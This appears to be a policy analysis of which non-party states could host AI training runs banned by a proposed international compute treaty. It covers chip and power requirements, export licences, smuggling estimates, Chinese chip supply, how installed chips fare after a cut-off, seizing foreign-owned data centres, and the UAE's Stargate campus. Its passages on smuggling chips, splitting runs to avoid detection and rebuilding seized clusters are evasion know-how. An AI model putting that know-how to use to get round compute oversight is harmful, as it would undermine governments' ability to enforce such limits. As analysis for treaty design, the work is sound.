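# Which states could host frontier-scale AI training outside an international agreement

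## What a state would need to host a frontier training run

An international agreement to limit AI training would be a treaty that caps or bans training AI models above a set amount of computation. No such treaty is in force. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used. States that join the agreement are its parties. A non-party is a haven if training that the agreement forbids to its parties can take place in the non-party's territory.

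A state could become a haven by running its own training project, or by hosting a company from a party state that leases a data centre there and moves its staff in. Either way, the project needs AI chips, electricity, money and engineers, and the amount of each depends on the size of the run.

### Why one state outside matters

In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, published a draft of such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22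 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

These are low limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. Regulations have set much higher thresholds. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a former American rule, used 10^26. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and because the same amount of computation yields a more capable model every year.

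The draft enforces the limits by controlling chips. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a standard unit for adding up different chips; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) At 40% of its top speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but need five years to reach 10^24. Some runs that require approval could therefore happen without it, but a banned run on one such cluster would be impractically slow.

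An international agreement would not bind states that stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that catching up would not in itself be a catastrophe, because it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. Still, they think the halt may have to last decades, much longer than that developer would need to catch up.

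They argue that a coalition containing both powers could attract nearly all other states. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on reluctant states. It would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and if that failed, members could disrupt those states' AI development by other means. They believe a coalition that was "very ASI-concerned" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) could bring in or suppress every other potential developer.

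This political judgement depends on the influence of two countries and on how frightened their governments are. It may well be right, but it covers every other state, and states differ in how many chips they have, who runs them and what the government would lose by giving them up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also thinks it likely that every state able to host frontier development would eventually sign, and treats the case where some don't as pessimistic.

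Finke's pessimistic case shows that a haven could also break the agreement without finishing a model. If a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the agreement's limit and starts to build the facilities, the parties have a reason to leave. Finke suggests that a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances", one of the grounds on which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that parties be free to leave at four months' notice.

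Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a different design, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only states with a certified system of frontier regulation could import the most advanced chips, so a state that stayed out would lose access to them from the start. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme assumes frontier training will keep getting bigger and more expensive. He writes that the case for it becomes much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites undercut that assumption.

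### Three sizes of run

Three sizes of training run cover the range that matters for a haven: 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins; 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the 2026 frontier; and 10^27 FLOP, about ten times larger than that frontier.

The figure of 10^26 rests on a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder and chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a chart of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another co-founder,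 Sam McCandlish, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs and that some models took far less than 10^26 FLOP. He also said that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some models appear to have used more computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum, used a guess of 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So 10^27 is more than most of the 2026 Claude models used,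 but at least one company has roughly reached it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 10^26 to 10^27 takes less than a year and a half.

backslashN called the Anthropic disclosure really bad news for proposals that rely on counting computation, since clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous models. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 make each operation worth about three older ones, in which case a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both can be right, because the computation needed is falling but has not yet fallen far. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the computation needed for a given level of ability drops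 to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028. This is why their draft restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of runs, a restriction that a haven would not face.

### Chips, megawatts and dollars

The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip can do in the time available. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Runs reach only part of that speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% of peak, one H100 does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

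Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives a price of about $25,000 for an H100, while the treaty draft's figure for 16 H100s works out to about $31,000 each. For developers that rent, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. The table allows 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per H100, which is the chip's 700-watt rating doubled as a rule of thumb to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

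| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Power | Price of the chips | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | $8–10 million | $1–2 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | $0.8–1 billion | $100–210 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | $8–10 billion | $1–2.1 billion |

Building a site for the 10^26 run would add at most about half a billion dollars. This assumes a price of about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* takes from data centre companies.

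The formula roughly matches a real run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. For that much compute, the formula gives about 13,000 chips over 90 days, or 73 days on Meta's 16,000 chips.

A training run needs fewer of the newer chips and somewhat less power. In the same article, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt cluster of 3.7 million GB200 chips, a later Nvidia generation, with a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If we halve that speed for a fair comparison with the older chips, the 10^26 run takes about 12,000 GB200s and 32 megawatts. At $3 million for a rack of 72 chips, the hardware costs about $500 million. The 10^27 run takes 120,000 chips, 320 megawatts and $5 billion. A 10^24 run needs two racks, or one if the developer can train in 8-bit arithmetic, as some now do.

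Two of the assumptions could change these numbers considerably. The 40% is generous, because Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with weaker memory and connections, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At an average of 20%, every chip count in the table doubles. The 90-day assumption, by contrast, raises the chip counts, since a longer run needs fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. A nine-month run could reach 10^26 with about 11,000 H100s. A haven with no prospect of buying better chips the following year might have less reason than a Californian company to stop at nine months.

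The 45 megawatts and 32,000 H100s in the middle row are not large amounts for a state. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had 350 megawatts when Epoch AI described it, about eight times as much power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that Broadcom, which makes AI chips to Google's design, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so 32,000 is about a day and a half of one supplier's output. Epoch AI also finds that the leading frontier developers, the companies a treaty would name first, together probably use under half of the world's AI computing power. The 10^27 run would be much harder for a state to host, because it would need about as much power as a large factory and few governments could buy the chips without being noticed.

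### Experiments and failed runs

All of this counts only the final run, which produces the released model. Developers first do smaller trial runs, make synthetic training data, and train models that fail or are never released. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining that developers do this because they want to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a long and costly run.

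Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, the final runs accounted for 9.6% of roughly $5 billion. The shares were similar at two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed their spending, with 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars. Denain and Wu also caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. But spending is the better guide to how many chips a state would need, because the state must obtain even the chips that sit idle between experiments.

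So the whole effort takes four to ten times as many chip-hours as the final run. A haven could supply them by using more chips or taking more time. With the 32,000 H100s in the middle row, a developer following MiniMax's pattern would need about 13 months, and one following OpenAI's would need two and a half years. If suppliers had cut the country off, the developer would have to keep the chips running all that time without spare parts.

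A latecomer could in theory skip many of those experiments by reading what the leaders publish or by training on the output of their models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that latecomers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. A haven would probably need the least if the developer had already done its experiments elsewhere and arrived with its methods worked out. In that case, something near the bare figures in the table might be enough for one model.

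Paying for a single 10^26 FLOP run would not be enough for a state to keep up with frontier developers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that money goes to serving customers, but the quarter's total is still 50 to 100 times the cost of renting the compute for one 10^26 FLOP run.

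### One run across several sites

The chips do not all have to be in one place. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this kind of training "distributed", meaning that one central coordinator directs several distant pools of chips, and distinguishes it from "decentralised" training. Many writers, including Epoch AI, use the two words more loosely.

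The simplest way to split training across sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, the sites divide a batch of training data, and each calculates how its share would adjust the model. They then exchange and combine these adjustments before the next step. The connection between sites must be fast enough that the chips are not idle much of the time.

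Epoch AI analysed an extreme case in which 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre and using 10 gigawatts in total, train a model of 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take almost five seconds of computing. Light would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the route through the fibre, and the full data exchange between sites would take about 220 milliseconds, adding at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would have to carry 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but it would cost only $410 million, under 1% of the price of the data centres. Traffic grows with model size, so a model of one trillion parameters with the same timing would need about 80 terabits per second, less than half the capacity of that cable.

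Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this simple method. Other methods cope better with slow links, and Epoch AI judges training over the internet technically feasible even at frontier scale. The largest such efforts are growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch thinks their organisers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

Companies split runs because no single site can get enough electricity. A haven aiming at 10^26 FLOP would rarely have that problem, since the 45 megawatts it would need fits on one modest site. It might still split a run to use chips already scattered among several owners' data centres, or to make the run harder to find. Two neighbouring havens with a good cable between them could also pool their chips. Splitting does not reduce the number of chips needed, and it adds points of failure and a good deal of engineering work,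 for which experienced engineers might be the haven's scarcest resource.

### Who has joined

How hard all this is to assemble depends on which states are inside the agreement. Two memberships make the most useful tests.

In membership A, the United States, China and the states whose companies make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are all parties. This is close to what Scher and colleagues propose, and to Finke's assumption that China and the members of NATO have signed. The parties can impose a supplier cut-off, which stops the sale of chips, parts, software and services to a non-party. Under a cut-off, a haven must rely on its installed stock (the AI chips already running in the country, whoever owns them) and whatever it can smuggle or make.

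In membership B, China stays outside and is by far the most important non-party. Finke estimates that China's models are around seven months behind the American ones, and the country is a distant second in its share of the world's AI computing power. Other non-parties would matter less as rivals at the frontier than as places where Chinese companies could build or as buyers of Chinese chips. A cut-off by the remaining parties would be incomplete from the start.

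If the United States stays outside, the frontier itself is outside the agreement, and no developer needs a haven to reach it.

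## Who supplies the chips and what a cut-off would do

No country makes a leading AI chip alone. Typically an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company manufactures it, and its memory comes from South Korea. A few governments could therefore stop sales to a haven. The effect would depend on the chips the haven already has, who runs them, and whether China has joined the agreement.

### The supply chain

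An AI chip consists mainly of a piece of silicon called the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which store data and feed it to the die. The leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, don't own the factories that make their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the chips' parts to only four manufacturers. TSMC makes the logic dies and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

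| Step | Main companies | States that could refuse | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
| Fabrication of logic | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, at half the transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, in small but growing volume |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
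| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Probably none before 2030 |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, Asus, many others | United States, Taiwan | Huawei and others |
| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom, others | United States | Huawei |

Most of these companies never deal with a haven directly. TSMC ships to Nvidia's order, and a haven buys finished chips, usually already inside servers. A cut-off therefore takes effect at the last sale, by the chip designer, the server maker or a distributor. The earlier steps matter if some company defies the agreement and keeps selling, because TSMC or the memory makers could then stop supplying that company. (A chip-making state that itself stayed outside would be a different problem.)

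Memory is the tightest of these steps. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The four American designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, but used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, which phones and PCs also need. A rich haven that commissioned its own chip might therefore outbid a phone maker for space at TSMC and still be unable to get memory for the chip.

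Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on wafers. Denying them to China matters most, because it limits the chips China could make for other countries. A Gulf state has no chip factory to put the machines in, so a refusal to supply one would change nothing for years.

Servers are the hardest step to police, since many companies build them and many more resell them. Networking is easier to overlook. A 10^26 FLOP training run on 12,000 Nvidia GB200 chips uses about 170 racks, and the chips in different racks must constantly exchange data. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack but only 100 to chips in other racks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch considers large networked systems the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, so if China stays outside the agreement, a haven could probably get its switches and optical links there.

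### American export licences

The United States already has most of the legal powers it would need for a cut-off. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into lettered groups and decides which goods need an export licence for each. Three groups matter for AI chips: D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in mid-2026 the bureau enforced the licence requirement for shipments to these groups, except to countries also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The Emirates, which joined A:5 that July, received separate terms.

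Companies in much of the rest of the world could buy the chips without a licence. To cut off a non-party there, Washington would have to extend the licence requirement to it, and could do so quickly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule adding Malaysia and four other countries took effect three days after its filing. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also allows the commerce secretary to designate more countries.

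Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on where it is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, it needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. Without this rule, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in a country that needs no licence and order the chips from there. The rule dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). After exporters asked whether it still applied, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

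This test was designed for China and works poorly against havens. It does not cover an American developer that moves its training to a haven, because the developer is headquartered in the United States. The agreement would need a rule barring parties' own companies from taking chips to non-parties.

American export law can also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can apply to a chip made abroad if the maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Leading chip factories use American machines, so in practice the rule covers Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips and most rival chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more goods. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule keeps the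 worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The licence rules also apply when a chip moves from one foreign country to another, or between companies in the same country.

All this gives one government wide discretion, which it can use to loosen controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sending three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. An agreement that left licensing to Washington's judgement would be vulnerable to similar reversals.

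Licences also govern where chips go much more than how they are used. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told legitimate data-centre operators that, until further notice, the clarification did not require them to stop using or servicing chips. A real cut-off would have to end servicing too, and the chips would keep running even then.

### How much leaks through

China is the best test of how well such controls work, because the United States has restricted China's chip purchases since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

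The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. An earlier estimate by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had a median of 452,000. This is close to Epoch's estimate, but the two are not independent because both borrow from a 2024 model by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

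A wealthy and determined state could perhaps smuggle in tens of thousands of chips over several years. A 10^26 run needs 32,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China. But smuggling would probably be harder for a small non-party than it was for China. China had an enormous number of buyers, and companies in many other countries could import the chips freely during those years. Under the draft treaty's monitoring, missing chips would be easier to notice in party states. A small non-party would also have to gather its chips into one working cluster, whereas China's were spread among many buyers. The 320,000 needed for a 10^27 run look out of reach for anyone except China.

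### China as the other supplier

In membership B, China stays outside the agreement, so a haven can legally seek chips from it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips that year are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by that measure. The Council on Foreign Relations also puts the share at 4%, and expects it to be 2% in 2027.

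Even this output depends on foreign parts. The main Ascend chip of 2025 contained logic made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million of them in December 2024 alone. That stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei, using only Chinese memory, might make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output by then.

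The Chinese firms bought most of their memory stockpile in a few months, and treaty talks would probably take much longer. A state that expected to stay outside the agreement could use that time to stockpile finished chips before a cut-off.

The percentages also understate Huawei's usefulness to a haven, which needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many Nvidia makes. Huawei's output falls as a percentage of Nvidia's by 2028 because Nvidia grows so fast, while Huawei's own production stays about the same or rises slightly. Half of the Ascends made in 2026 have slower memory and suit only part of the work of answering users. The rest come to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, so 32,000 would be about 6% of them, and the 320 needed for a 10^24 run would be a few hours of production.

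Horinger, Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what the Chinese option would cost. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), it holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. At the same ratios, 32,000 H100-equivalents would draw 67 megawatts before cooling and cost about $2.5 billion. The same capacity in H100s would cost up to $1.5 billion, including the building, but an oil state could easily pay the difference.

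Software may be the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A haven with a new team would probably need Huawei's engineers on site for months, since one of China's best developers struggled with that support. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers use it, but for now a shipment of chips without engineers would be much less useful than its size in H100-equivalents would imply.

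China also has few chips to spare. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek wants them for serving users and has no plans to train on them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek alone could take half of that output. Other Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for the same domestic memory, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the country's shortage to get worse.

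If China is outside the agreement, it is the main haven, and it would have little reason to train its own frontier models abroad. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger could finish a 10^26 run in about five weeks, and at half that efficiency in ten. A larger site that uses Huawei chips, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), already has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 in late 2027, enough on paper for 10^27 FLOP in under three months. Smaller states might get enough Chinese chips to break the draft treaty's 10^24 limit, and perhaps enough for one 10^26 run, but they would be waiting behind Chinese customers. A government can still export scarce goods for political reasons, and giving an ally 6% of a year's better chips would not be ruinous.

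This could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates, on deliberately optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026. At that level, China would have many chips to export. An agreement meant to last for decades would have to include China or keep chipmaking equipment out of China for much of that time.

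### An installed stock after a cut-off

If the cut-off stops all new chips, the haven will still have its installed stock, which will shrink first through breakage. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days, and faulty chip memory another 72 times. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. The real loss was probably lower, because technicians can reset or repair some faulty chips. But the haven could not get replacements from suppliers as Meta could, and its machines may fail more often as they age.

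The table shows a haven that starts with 50,000 H100s and loses 9% of its chips each year. The third column gives the largest run the working chips could complete in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. The last column compares the haven's share of the world's computing power with its share on the day of the cut-off, assuming the world total keeps doubling every seven months.

| Years after cut-off | Working chips | Largest 90-day run | Share of world total (day of cut-off = 100) |
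|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 |
| 1 | 45,500 | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 28 |
| 2 | 41,400 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 |
| 3 | 37,700 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 |
| 5 | 31,200 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.2 |

The haven's share in the last column falls almost entirely because the stock of chips elsewhere grows. A doubling time of seven months is short, but the order of magnitude is plausible. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's smuggling figures, and Nvidia's 2026 output alone would double that. A successful agreement might slow chip production, and the haven would then keep more of its share.

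A cut-off would therefore do much to keep a haven from overtaking the parties, but little to prevent a single forbidden run. After five years without a delivery, this haven could still train a model at about the scale of the 2026 frontier, and better algorithms might make that model considerably more capable. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the haven's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after three years would achieve as much as about 3 × 10^27 FLOP using 2026 methods. This assumes the haven can keep up with algorithmic progress, which would be harder if the parties had stopped publishing better algorithms and banned the research, as the draft treaty proposes.

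Spare parts would matter most to a haven with only just enough chips. A haven with more chips could take parts from dead servers to repair others, and could keep training for longer as its stock shrinks. Fans, power supplies, cables and optical links also fail. China could supply many replacements if it is outside the agreement. Otherwise, the haven would need to stockpile them before the cut-off, which would cost little compared with the chips.

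Losing software updates would be a slower problem. Nvidia's drivers and programming tools run on the customer's own machines, and much of the software for training models is open source, so a working cluster should generally keep working right after the cut-off. Its engineers would stop receiving security patches and could not ask Nvidia to fix faults in the chips' built-in software. New kinds of model might also run badly on old software versions. A competent team could manage for some years by changing as little as possible.

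Large American cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. That period reflects how long a server is worth keeping, which is often shorter than how long it works. A company that can get newer chips retires old ones partly because they do less work for the same electricity. A haven with cheap gas and no prospect of getting new chips would keep using the old ones.

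Operator control is what could end a haven's computing overnight. A foreign cloud company can typically manage its machines from abroad, through accounts and software it controls. If it joins the cut-off, it can lock out local users at once and call its staff home. Where such companies own most of a country's chips, the table above mostly counts chips that the government does not control unless it takes the buildings by force.

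### If the host seizes a data centre

If a government sent soldiers into an American-owned data centre with 50,000 H100s, the owner would probably have time to revoke the accounts, delete the encryption keys and erase the disks remotely. If it had seen the crisis coming, it might have done so days before. Erasing the data would not damage the chips, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so the government would most likely end up with working hardware and blank disks.

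Engineers who knew such systems could then reinstall everything from public software. The hard part would be working out how the network connects tens of thousands of chips, and getting them all to run one job reliably, without the previous operator's records. That might take an experienced team weeks and an inexperienced one many months. Local technicians who had worked at the site would be extremely valuable, so the government would presumably try to keep them.

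After that, the host could run any model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and begin training its own. It could not run the owner's private models unless it had captured readable copies, and an owner that feared seizure might never have stored them there. Not every site would be suited to large training runs. A site built to serve users may have weaker links between racks, which would leave chips idle during a large run.

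The type of chip also affects how easily a host could use a site it seized. Nvidia sells to thousands of customers, so many engineers outside the company know how to use its products. Google's own chips are harder to take over. According to Epoch AI, Google connects up to 9,216 of them through optical switches that it can rearrange. The software that manages the whole system also belongs to Google, so a host that seized one of these sites might get very little out of it.

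The host also could not hide a seizure. The owner would know exactly what it had lost, and outsiders can monitor a site of this size by satellite. Epoch AI dated the opening of Horinger's buildings partly by watching the cooling fans in satellite images. The parties would therefore know where the forbidden training was likely to happen and roughly how fast it could go. The host would gain a stock of chips that could only shrink, and would lose future deliveries and probably most foreign investment in technology.

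A government planning ahead would do better to have a local company buy the chips and run them with its own staff than to rely on seizing a data centre later. No foreign operator could then shut the host out, and the data centre would still work after a cut-off.

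## The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf. Abu Dhabi is the largest and has most of the oil. The country plans one of the biggest AI data centre projects outside the United States, and since July 2026 some Emirati buyers have been able to import American AI chips without a licence. But American companies will operate much of the new computing capacity, and the country depends partly on American forces for its defence.

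### The campus and Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. The company is therefore close to the state, although American export law treats the two separately.

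The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia will supply its GB300 chips, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is also paying for the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. An Emirati company will therefore probably own nearly everything on a site run by American companies.

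As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI counted no working chips there. It expected the first two buildings to open in December with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents. That date is uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old and Epoch judged progress partly by a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. In late October, G42 was still promising the first 200 megawatts in 2026 without giving an exact date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

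In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that the first chips had arrived, The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports. He did not say how many, but Washington had by then authorised only 35,000 for G42. The first phase will probably hold about 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), so even delivery of all 35,000 would have left most of the first two buildings empty.

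Epoch AI's median projection is that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028, with about 2.02 million H100-equivalents at a cost of $37.9 billion. Epoch assumes eight more buildings of 100 megawatts each, but the November 2025 image showed no clear sign of work on any of them. The full site would have five times the power of the first two buildings and eight times their computing capacity, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips.

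| | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42's first Nvidia delivery | Number undisclosed | In the country since May |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW, 253,000 H100-equivalents | Due in December |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW, 2.02 million H100-equivalents | Projection for January 2028 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | Plan under revision, no date |

The country also has 25 older data centres run by Khazna, an Emirati operator, with 230 megawatts in total, according to Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. They average about 9 megawatts, a fifth of what a 10^26 run on H100s needs, so a developer would have to join several. American cloud companies also have chips in the country. The first American licences under the 2025 deal reportedly went to a limited set of companies that did not include G42, according to Semafor's *G42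 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

### Energy and money

G42 says nuclear, solar and gas plants will power the campus. At its full size of 5 gigawatts, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That implies national demand of about 20 gigawatts. The full campus would strain the power system, but a single forbidden training run would not, since a 10^26 FLOP run would need 45 megawatts, about 0.2% of demand, and a 10^27 FLOP run would need 450 megawatts, about 2%.

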